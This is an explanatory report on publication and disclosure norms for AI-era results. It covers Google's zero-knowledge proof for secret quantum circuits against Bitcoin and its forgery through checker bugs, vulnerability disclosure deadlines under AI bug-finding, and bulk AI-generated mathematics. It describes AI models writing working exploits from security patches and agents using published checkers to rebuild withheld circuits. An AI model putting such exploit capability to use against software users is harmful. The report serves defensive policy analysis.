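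The solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, said Google had engaged with the US government, and urged other research teams to disclose in the same way. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, gave a messier account, in which the proof was a compromise. Gidney had found the improvement about a year earlier and wanted to publish it as usual, but accepted the proof after meeting objections.

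#### What the proof shows

The circuit in question adds two points on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. This is the most expensive step in the attack. The proof works as follows:

1. Google wrote a program that tests such circuits, and published it.
2. The program takes the secret circuit and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that Google also published. Google cannot later substitute a different circuit without changing the fingerprint.
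3. The program uses the circuit itself to generate 9,024 test inputs that look random. Google cannot choose easy ones, because any change to the circuit produces a new set.
4. The program simulates the circuit on every input, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit uses only a restricted set of operations.
5. Special software records the program's execution and turns the record into a short proof that the program ran correctly and the circuit passed. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

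For one of the two circuits, the proof shows that Google had a design with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates that gave the right answer on all the test inputs. If a circuit were wrong on more than 1 per cent of all inputs, its chance of passing would be at most

0.99^9,024 ≈ 2^(−130)

which is too small to overcome even by trying vast numbers of slightly different circuits. A circuit that was wrong once in a thousand times could pass after roughly 8,000 tries. That hardly matters here, because the attack still works if the circuit makes a few errors.

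The proof covers one addition, and readers get the cost of the whole attack by calculation. The attack needs 28 additions, each with a table lookup that costs another 3 × 2^16 gates, so the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 81 million

which is within the 90 million that Google announced. The number of physical qubits and the running time depend on further assumptions about hardware, and the proof does not test those.

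#### The forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof with better figures. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that it had exploited bugs in Google's testing program and had made no quantum breakthrough. The program did not check that every operation in the circuit had a valid code. Keegan Ryan, who found the bugs, used invalid codes that made the program carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. Another bug let a circuit erase a qubit in a way that no quantum computer could. The forged circuit used nearly six million Toffoli gates, but the proof put the number at zero. The circuit needed 1,164 qubits, 11 fewer than Google's smaller design.

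Google patched the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version on 15 April. The bugs did not affect their scientific claims, but they showed that a reader who cannot inspect a circuit has to trust the software that checks it. Few experts in quantum computing are qualified to audit that software. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the simulator and good instructions. A laboratory that uses this method should therefore publish the checking program and invite attacks on it before anyone relies on the proof.

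#### The reproduction

On 1 June, 63 days after the paper reached a cryptography archive, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria on matching the secret circuits. Schrottenloher's paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), describes designs with about 1.5 per cent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He also published the code. His paper mentions no help from AI.

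Its main idea came from Google. Members of the same team had described a more efficient way to multiply numbers in an October 2025 paper about a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points on a curve. Gidney wrote that the team had known all along that anyone who read its earlier papers could make the connection, and had not expected the secret to last the year.

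AI played a larger part in what followed. On 30 May the company Eigen Labs had opened a public competition to improve such circuits, using the testing software that Google had released with its proof, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people took part, many with AI agents that wrote and tested the changes. Justin Drake co-wrote both *ECDSA.Fail* and Google's paper.

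The competition scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its gates, so lower was better.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.2 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 3.0 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 2.9 billion |
| Competition, best by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million | 1.5 billion |
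| Competition, adapted for a real attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | 2.0 billion |

The adapted version is the fairer comparison, because the competition made the task easier by supplying one of the two points as ordinary data. Even with that version, the groups counted resources somewhat differently, and Long and colleagues do not claim to have formally beaten Google.

The agents did not find the main idea themselves. No entry used it until Schrottenloher had adapted it to elliptic curves, and the agents then quickly applied and refined it. The competition was only days old by then, so their failure to find the idea is weak evidence about what they could have done with more time. By October, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had worked for 53 hours on the most resource-intensive part of point addition, with only occasional prompts from people. It found a design with 12 per cent more qubits but 17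 times fewer gates than the smallest previous design, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*.

This kind of proof becomes riskier to publish as AI capabilities grow. Outsiders need the checking program to know what the proof shows, but an AI agent can use the same program to score its own attempts at rebuilding the secret. By publishing the program, Google in effect gave such agents a target and an automatic way to measure their progress towards it.

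#### What the withholding achieved

The circuits stayed secret for two months, and no machine could have run them in that time. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography will take more than three years. Google's own deadline is 2029, and The Block reports that Ethereum is aiming for December of that year. Others replicated the circuits long before the replacement could be finished, so withholding them could not have protected anyone for long.

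The announcement may have shortened the lag. Gidney had the improvement for most of a year before March, and the multiplication method had been in print for five months, yet nobody else had published a comparable circuit. One appeared two months after Google announced that such a circuit existed. Schrottenloher was already working on the problem and might have got there anyway, but Gidney also thinks such announcements are self-defeating because they draw attention to a small field, reveal that a solution exists, and show a violent adversary whom to threaten for it. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

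These three objections apply to announcing any secret result, with or without a proof. The proof added credibility, which did some good here because people could take the figures seriously before Schrottenloher confirmed that they were achievable. Publishing the circuits would have done this better. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that Schrottenloher gave people planning their defences designs they could check for themselves, which they had already needed in March.

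The experiment therefore failed to keep the circuits from attackers, though learning this did little harm. The method might work better for a flaw that defenders can repair in weeks, if nothing the authors have already published reveals it. Even then, researchers should eventually publish the details. Trail of Bits notes that they normally do so about 30 days after a patch becomes available, partly because defenders need the details too.

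### Announcing only that a result exists

A laboratory can also leave out the proof, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. This gives rivals a less specific goal than Google's figures did, but it also gives defenders less information to plan with and other scientists nothing to check. Withholding the proof relies on readers being unable to get far from a hint, an assumption that becomes less safe as AI systems make it easy to try many approaches at once.

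How much to announce depends on which part is dangerous. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, compared Google's choice with that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need. Their calculation stayed secret because the number itself was dangerous, since anyone who knew it would know that a bomb was practical. In Google's case, the number was what defenders needed most, and the team judged that the danger lay in the method.

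Saying nothing publicly avoids starting a race, but it contributes nothing to science and works only until a privately warned defender talks or someone else makes the discovery.

### Making the choice

Before publishing, a laboratory can give an AI agent everything it plans to release, along with its own earlier papers, and see whether the agent can work out what it plans to withhold. The agent should run on the laboratory's own computers, because working on a secret with a competitor's tool can be awkward, as Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes problem shows. If the agent succeeds, withholding the material will protect very little. A failure is reassuring only for a while, because the published text will still be available when better agents arrive.

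The table assumes that AI systems will read whatever becomes public.

| Situation | What to release | What AI could do with it | Reconsider when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little, or defenders can respond quickly | Everything | Explain it to anyone who asks | An obvious extension would be dangerous |
| The idea is safe but the full recipe is not | The paper without the sensitive details | Fill in the gaps from other papers | An agent rebuilds the recipe |
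| Larger versions are more dangerous, and early ones would reveal problems | Small versions first | Help outsiders build the next one | Someone else releases an equivalent |
| A few identifiable people need the data | A public summary, with the data held by an independent body | Generate similar data | Public tools can do this, or the defence changes |
| Many people need to use a model, but few need its weights | Access through the developer's servers | Train a rival model on its answers | An open-weight model matches it on a private test |
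| People want the weights, and the dangerous knowledge is easy to separate | Weights trained without that knowledge | Help someone train it back in | Tests show that the ability remains or has returned |
| Defenders need a reliable figure, and earlier papers do not reveal the method | The figure with a zero-knowledge proof | Use the checking program to search for the method | Someone gets close to the figure |
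| Defenders can act on a general warning | The fact that a result exists | Try many approaches to the same problem | Someone names the method or the target |
| Even a hint would start a race | Nothing in public, and a private briefing for defenders | Make the same discovery independently | A rumour spreads |

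## Setting disclosure deadlines when AI finds software flaws

For one kind of finding, a flaw in someone else's software, researchers had a settled release schedule long before AI systems could produce it. Most of them follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the software's maker privately and publishing the details after a set time or a fix. It usually has five steps:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes instructions for reproducing it.
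2. The finder sends these privately to the company that makes the software or, if it is open-source, to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. This starts the clock.
3. The maker checks the report and writes a fix. If nobody answers, the finder may turn to an outside coordinator.
4. The maker releases the fix, known as a patch, and users install it.
5. The finder publishes the technical details some time after the patch, or when the deadline passes without one.

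Until the last step, everyone who knows the details keeps them secret, under what security researchers call an embargo.

The deadline is a compromise between two older positions that Google (2010) described. One side wanted finders to give the maker a chance to patch before publishing the flaw, so that attackers wouldn't learn about it in the meantime. The other wanted finders to tell everybody at once, because attackers might already know about the flaw. Publicity also lets users protect themselves and pushes makers to hurry. Google noted that there was no consensus on which was safer.

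Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, popularised a 90-day deadline for disclosing them. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for cases where the rule worked badly, such as when a company's monthly update was due two days after the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). The best argument for 90 days was that companies could meet it. According to Security Magazine, they were fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws Project Zero reported in time when the team reviewed its policy for 2020.

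The rule assumes that flaws arrive slowly enough for makers to deal with each one, that a fix takes less than 90 days, and that few other people will find the same flaw in the meantime. The security analyst Himanshu Anand says in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that the rule also assumes attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack.

### Anthropic's dashboard

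The best public record of how AI affects the first two assumptions comes from Anthropic, which uses Claude to search open-source software for flaws. Six outside security firms check many of the findings, and a dashboard counts what happens to them. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives the totals for 22 May 2026, and Anthropic has since published those for 2 November, 164 days later. ("Disclosed" on the dashboard means that Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public.)

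| | 22 May | 2 November | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Known patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Disclosed but not known patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched almost tripled. At the same pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws to them.

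Writing the patches does not seem to cause the delay. In May, fixing a flaw of high or critical severity took two weeks on average. If every report took two weeks and maintainers started on each immediately, only about 300 would be open at any moment (21 a day for 14 days). Most of the 4,458 must therefore be waiting for someone to start on them, or will never get a patch.

Some of the unpatched reports don't need a patch. About 3,200 reports went to maintainers without the outside firms checking them, so some may be false alarms, and maintainers may decide that other flaws are real but not worth fixing. The patch count is also incomplete. Anthropic may not hear about every fix, and its *About this dashboard* defines "patched" as a fix that landed after the report, which excludes flaws that maintainers had repaired before the report. A patch also protects nobody until users install it. The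 same page says Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals. If the May totals contained duplicates too, the number of distinct flaws disclosed rose by more than 21 a day.

By November, roughly 28,000 candidate flaws had neither gone through an outside firm nor been sent straight to a maintainer. The firms had confirmed about 6,000 flaws but reported only 1,862 of them, which Anthropic attributes to capacity limitations. The deadline is counted from when a maintainer gets the report, so none of the unreported candidates or confirmed flaws has one, although somebody else could find them at any time.

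Even the deadlines that did apply were not firm. In June, for *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked individual ledger entries and found ten flaws past the 90-day limit that Anthropic had not made public, with 168 more due to reach the limit within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of high and critical severity, and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. Publishing the reports on time might have exposed many users, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences have less reason to hurry to meet the next.

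### Three sets of rules

Accounts of Anthropic's disclosure deadlines differ because the policy changed in November 2026 and now uses 45 days for a different purpose. The first version, which Anthropic had published by March 2026, gave software makers a 90-day deadline, and Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which Anthropic posted on 16 November, cut the deadline to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, and cut the wait after a patch to 30 days.

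Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, already lists the new deadlines, but they apply only to reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline.

Both versions also contain an apparent contradiction, which Garrity noticed in the first. Anthropic aims to share details at the deadline or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, yet it also waits weeks after a patch to share them. Perhaps it means to announce a patched flaw immediately and hold back only what would help someone exploit it, but it should make this clear to maintainers.

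Project Zero also changed its rule in mid-November. Since 2021 it had given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and then given users another 30 to install the patch. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) says that Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

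In October, OpenAI proposed a plan for handling critical flaws in widely used software, but did not settle on how many days the embargo should last. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) lists the embargo's length among the questions on which OpenAI wants advice.

| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 2027 | Project Zero | OpenAI's October plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
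| Deadline | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days, later 60, then 30 | Open |
| More time | 14 days if a fix is under way | The same | Rare exceptions for hardware | Depends on leaks, attacks and progress |
| Wait after a patch | 45 days | 30 days | None | Guidance follows the patch |
| Early notice | Private, if a flaw affects many projects | The same | Public, naming the product but not the flaw | Private, in stages |
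| Pace of reports | By agreement before a large batch | The same | No allowance for volume | Maintainers lead the response |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, with up to 7 more | The same | 7 days, under a separate Google policy | Reconsider the timetable |

Project Zero does not vary its deadline with severity, correctly reasoning that attackers are no more likely to notice a severe flaw than a minor one. But a severe flaw does more damage if an attacker finds it, and a maintainer with 20 reports needs to know which to fix first. Severity matters less for Project Zero's own reports, because it files only flaws it considers serious.

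Some repairs that used to be on time will be late under the shorter deadlines. Google's Android team took 71 days to patch a set of flaws that Project Zero reported in November 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). From February, a repair that took as long would arrive 11 days after the details were published.

OpenAI's plan is most detailed on early notice. While the maintainers test a fix, they can tell a few organisations that need time to prepare, such as a distributor adapting the fix to an older version or a security company writing filters to block attacks. Governments get notice next, then a wider group of providers and operators. The maintainers choose whom to tell based on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information.

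The plan grew out of two months' work on flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Details of PHP2Shell, which the security firm Calif had found, leaked before the agreed date, so PHP's developers had to release their fix early. In November, details of Calif's next big find, a flaw in Java, also leaked early, and Hackaday reports that the makers released fixes the same afternoon. Each organisation that gets early notice is another possible source of a leak. OpenAI has also asked for advice on this.

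Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* has publicly listed the maker, product and deadline of each new report since July 2025, partly so that companies that build on other firms' software can expect a fix. Naming the product was less risky when few people could do much with the name, but anyone with a capable model can now have it search the product for flaws. Until a deadline passes, Anthropic's ledger shows dates, severity and a digital fingerprint of each report, but not the project's name.

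Project Zero dropped the wait after a patch because the patch shows attackers where to look. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of this. Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits from 18 security patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. It wrote the first within an hour of the patch becoming available, 18 days before the Firefox release containing that fix. In a harder test on Windows, without source code, the model wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each.

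Anthropic still waits 30 days, and its own results give some support for the delay. The model did not produce an exploit from ten of the 18 Firefox patches, and published details might have helped someone exploit those flaws too. Google is not consistent on this either. Its programme for rewarding outside researchers will automatically publish their best reports, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*.

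### How often two finders hit the same flaw

Studies from before AI-driven discovery disagreed about how often outsiders independently find a known flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders found 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a private stockpile of more than 200 flaws and exploits within a year, or about 1.4 per cent in 90 days at a constant rate. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 reported flaws and estimated the rate at 15 to 20 per cent in a year, and for Android at 20 per cent within 90 days. A 90-day embargo was therefore either very safe or moderately risky, depending on which sample the flaw more closely resembled.

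All the newer evidence suggests that rediscovery has become more common. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023. Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers pay nothing at an online store, and learned that ten others had reported it within six weeks. The security company Wiz independently found the PHP flaws. Another company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much web traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. In the most serious case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but people who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

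None of this gives a rediscovery rate comparable to the 2017 figures. Google's duplicates would have increased with total reports even if each flaw's chance of rediscovery had stayed the same. A checkout that charges nothing is also easier to notice than a memory error deep in a browser. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. It could calculate one from its own reports by counting how many reached maintainers who had already heard about the flaw from someone else, and measuring how long after Claude's discovery those reports arrived.

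### Receiving flaws in bulk

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the first organizations to receive AI findings in bulk. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account. Claude Opus 4.6 found its first flaw in 20 minutes. By the time the team had checked and submitted that flaw, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked the team to send everything at once without checking it first, even if some of the crashes had nothing to do with security.

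Over two weeks, Claude searched nearly 6,000 files, and the team submitted 112 reports. Twenty-two were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla dealt with most of the reports in its next release. Its engineers said that a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw, and a proposed patch helped them trust the reports.

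Four in five of the reports were not vulnerabilities, and Mozilla could sort through them because it has a security team, which many open-source projects lack. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. Jeremy Stanley, who handles reports for several open-source projects, described "a seemingly unending deluge" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley also sees maintainers using AI tools to write fixes, so repair is getting faster too, but judging by the dashboard's figures, it is not nearly fast enough.

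### Shorter deadlines, longer deadlines or more repairs

The argument for shorter deadlines is that keeping a flaw secret gives little protection when many people can find it. Project Zero also has to manage its workload, because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. But a deadline doesn't itself stop an attacker from finding a flaw, so it helps only if it gets the maker to fix the flaw sooner or gives users a chance to protect themselves.

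A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that makers take two months to fix a flaw, and let u be the chance that an unpatched flaw stays hidden from attackers for a month. With a long deadline, attackers learn of a share 1 − u² of the flaws before the fix. Now set a deadline of one month. A share s of makers manage to finish in time, while the rest still take two months and see their flaws published unpatched. Attackers then learn of

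s(1 − u) + (1 − s) = 1 − su

which is lower than 1 − u² only if s is greater than u. If nine in ten flaws would have stayed hidden for the month, more than nine in ten makers have to speed up before the short deadline does any good. If only half would have stayed hidden, just over half the makers have to. On RAND's 2017 estimate u was about 0.995, so a 30-day deadline would have needed almost perfect compliance.

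The calculation counts a flaw known to one attacker as just as bad as one that everybody can read about, which makes short deadlines look better than they are. It also leaves out what users can do without a patch, which has the opposite effect. For example, people who could not update Java in November could switch off the vulnerable code with a start-up setting once they knew about it.

Those who want longer deadlines doubt that s can rise much. The companies that receive the most reports from Project Zero told it that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that makers with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over 14 months. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be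 given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up".

Some flaws cannot be fixed within a short deadline. Anthropic agrees on a separate timetable for hard-to-update systems, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography, which no single maker can patch, would need even longer. Anthropic's new deadlines also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. If many of the reports that go straight to maintainers are unreviewed, a large share of Claude's findings will have no deadline.

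A third approach ties the deadline to how quickly a project can fix flaws. Suppose a project can fix two flaws a week and someone finds 20. If the finder reports them all at once with a 30-day deadline, the project fixes eight in time and attackers can read about the other 12. If the finder reports two a week, the project meets every deadline, but the maintainers don't hear about the last two flaws for nine weeks. Pacing keeps the maintainers from being overwhelmed and improves the record of deadlines met, but the last flaw is not fixed any sooner. If the finder supplies tested patches and the project can then handle five flaws a week, it can fix all 20 in four weeks.

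Only extra repair capacity shortens the wait for a fix. Anthropic already includes a proposed patch with a report where it can, and gives some open-source maintainers free access to Claude. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, started Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects. A norm could go further and require whoever finds flaws in bulk to pay for repairs in proportion to the number they find. It should also start a second clock at discovery, so that spacing out reports cannot hide how long a confirmed flaw has been waiting. If a project is overloaded, the finder should at least send the maintainers a list of all confirmed flaws and their severity, so that they can choose which to handle first.

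Three measurements would do most to settle the argument. The first is u, which finders can estimate from duplicate reports, although the true figure will be lower because attackers do not file reports. The second is s, for which Project Zero's schedule provides a natural experiment, because the same team will report to many of the same companies under deadlines of 90, 60 and 30 days and plans to keep tracking whether each flaw has a fix. The third is whether a proposed patch speeds up repair, which Anthropic could test by comparing similar reports with and without one. If the share of flaws fixed on time drops sharply after February 2027, Project Zero will have 11 months to reconsider the step to 30 days.

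## Publishing results that AI systems produce in bulk

Publication norms for mathematics produced by AI have to deal with a shortage of readers. A proof is of little use until other people have checked it, connected it with what they already know and learned to use its ideas. In autumn 2026, AI systems began producing proofs much faster than mathematicians could do any of this. There is rarely a reason to withhold these proofs, because most mathematics doesn't put anyone at risk the way a backlog of AI-found software flaws does.

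### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI had begun in August with ten results, each with a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices. Specialists then spent days on the nearly 250-page paper. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had at first said that no one had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

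On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included work on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people had edited. OpenAI also published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, whereas thousands of agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

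The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof and has revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but they reflect only the errors noticed early. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof, whereas all ten results in August had one.

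Knowing that the model attempted 4,000 problems helps readers judge how many errors may remain. If it had written convincing but wrong proofs for just 1 per cent of them, and OpenAI had released all those proofs, about 40 of the 372 families would be wrong, or more than one in ten. A low error rate per attempt can therefore lead to a much higher error rate among the published results.

### What a formal proof certifies

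On the day of the release, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues published a study of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof. They showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

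That could easily happen. OpenAI's models wrote and checked the Lean version in a further 17 hours, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports. A model that gets stuck while translating one step may find another way to prove it, and the computer will accept any valid route. For readers to rely on both the paper and the code, three things have to be true:

1. The formal theorem, including its definitions, means the same as the theorem that the authors announced.
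2. The formal proof establishes the formal theorem.
3. The argument in the paper is the argument in the formal proof.

Lean checks that a formal proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the paper's claim or that the paper's written proof is correct. For example, a paper could prove Pythagoras's theorem by cutting up squares and make a mistake in the cutting, while its Lean file proves the theorem with similar triangles. Lean would accept the file even though the written proof is wrong. Similarly, if someone announces that a difficult equation has a solution, but defines "solution" so loosely that zero always counts, Lean will accept a proof that doesn't address the difficult case.

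A mismatch does little harm to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more to mathematicians who want to use the paper's intermediate steps, because the computer may never have checked them. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in October that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

### What mathematicians asked for

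The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) warned in June that the difficulty with formal proofs is translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. A working group of 16 wrote it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and say when they cannot trace an idea's source. It also asks professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed outlets, because press releases reach the public before specialists have evaluated a result.

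The working group acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions. A journal can enforce the Declaration against authors who submit to it, but a company can post manuscripts on its own site without a journal. The Declaration also states that it reflects the technology of May 2026, and dating any norm this way is useful. Most of its advice is for people who use AI in their own papers, but four months later the largest batch of results came from a company.

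On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which takes time and human interaction. A company that aims at the solution can therefore reach it without understanding it. The medallists also complained that rushed announcements leave no time to write a result up properly, isolate its new methods or cite earlier work. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their warning that mass-producing true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground". They accepted that AI could speed up genuine understanding.

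The most detailed rules come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of AGMAI's members about setting up an advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the nine members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

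The group consulted mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before the October release. The document separates results by whether anybody understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, they should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody fully understands it, the laboratory has further duties.

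| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Released results from such a model, and plans further tests |
| Search the literature, cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and is looking at alternatives |
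| Give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Described the general procedure and average computing, and summarised the reasoning for ten families |
| Provide formal proofs where possible, and state clearly what is missing | Provided them for about 42 per cent of main results, and is adding more |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Said that it had posed about 4,000 |
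| Pay for work on human understanding, through existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on these recommendations. The company followed them best where its staff could easily produce the information, such as the number of problems posed. It followed them less well on attribution, which had already been a problem in August. AGMAI left the mathematical community to assess how well OpenAI had followed the advice, so nobody is specifically responsible for checking.

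The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing, objected to the whole exercise. It wrote that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central request to stop such testing (AHM, 2026). Stopping would certainly reduce the pressure on readers, but it depends on every capable laboratory agreeing. The recommendations about how to release results are useful even if only one laboratory follows them.

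### Who signs a paper that an AI system wrote

The Leiden Declaration reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. AGMAI similarly describes the traditional norm as requiring authors to understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The manuscript of OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, has no physicist's name on it. A blogger at Columbia University complained about this in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, thinking that physicists had probably helped to produce the manuscript.

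Readers use an author's name to learn who had the ideas and who will answer for the mistakes. If an AI system found the argument, naming it as the author credits the ideas more accurately, but it doesn't give readers anyone to correct an error. A company can correct errors, as OpenAI did on 7 October, although readers can't tell from its name whether any employee understands the proof. The Declaration's rule gives readers a person to ask, but it fits badly when no human can honestly claim to have had the idea or to fully understand it.

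A norm could avoid much of this dispute by requiring three separate statements: which system produced the argument, which people, if any, have understood it, and who will handle corrections. The second statement also determines which of AGMAI's two sets of rules applies.

### The Yang–Mills shepherds

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists, meaning that it has a rigorous foundation, and that it predicts no massless particles. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), an earlier post on the same Columbia blog, quotes a company announcement that OpenAI's model wrote a proof of existence on 9 September and that the Lean version was ready on 16 October.

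OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but did not publish the 1,147-page proof. It gave the proof to five physicists, chaired by David Gross, who called themselves a shepherding committee. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they had neither expected nor asked for the claim, and thought they should check that it was correct and its citations were fair before passing it on. They also wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not only OpenAI.

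AGMAI called for immediate release. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that in September the group had warned that laboratories with proprietary models could create a two-tier system and leave other mathematicians behind. Giving a chosen committee early access makes the inequality worse, because its members can start on the next result while their colleagues wait to see the first. Distrust was already high. *Getting Access*, another post on the Columbia blog, reports that a recent physics workshop limited some panels to academics because participants feared that AI companies would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. The post also describes a small group of American theorists seeking preferred access to three companies' models, but this is hearsay.

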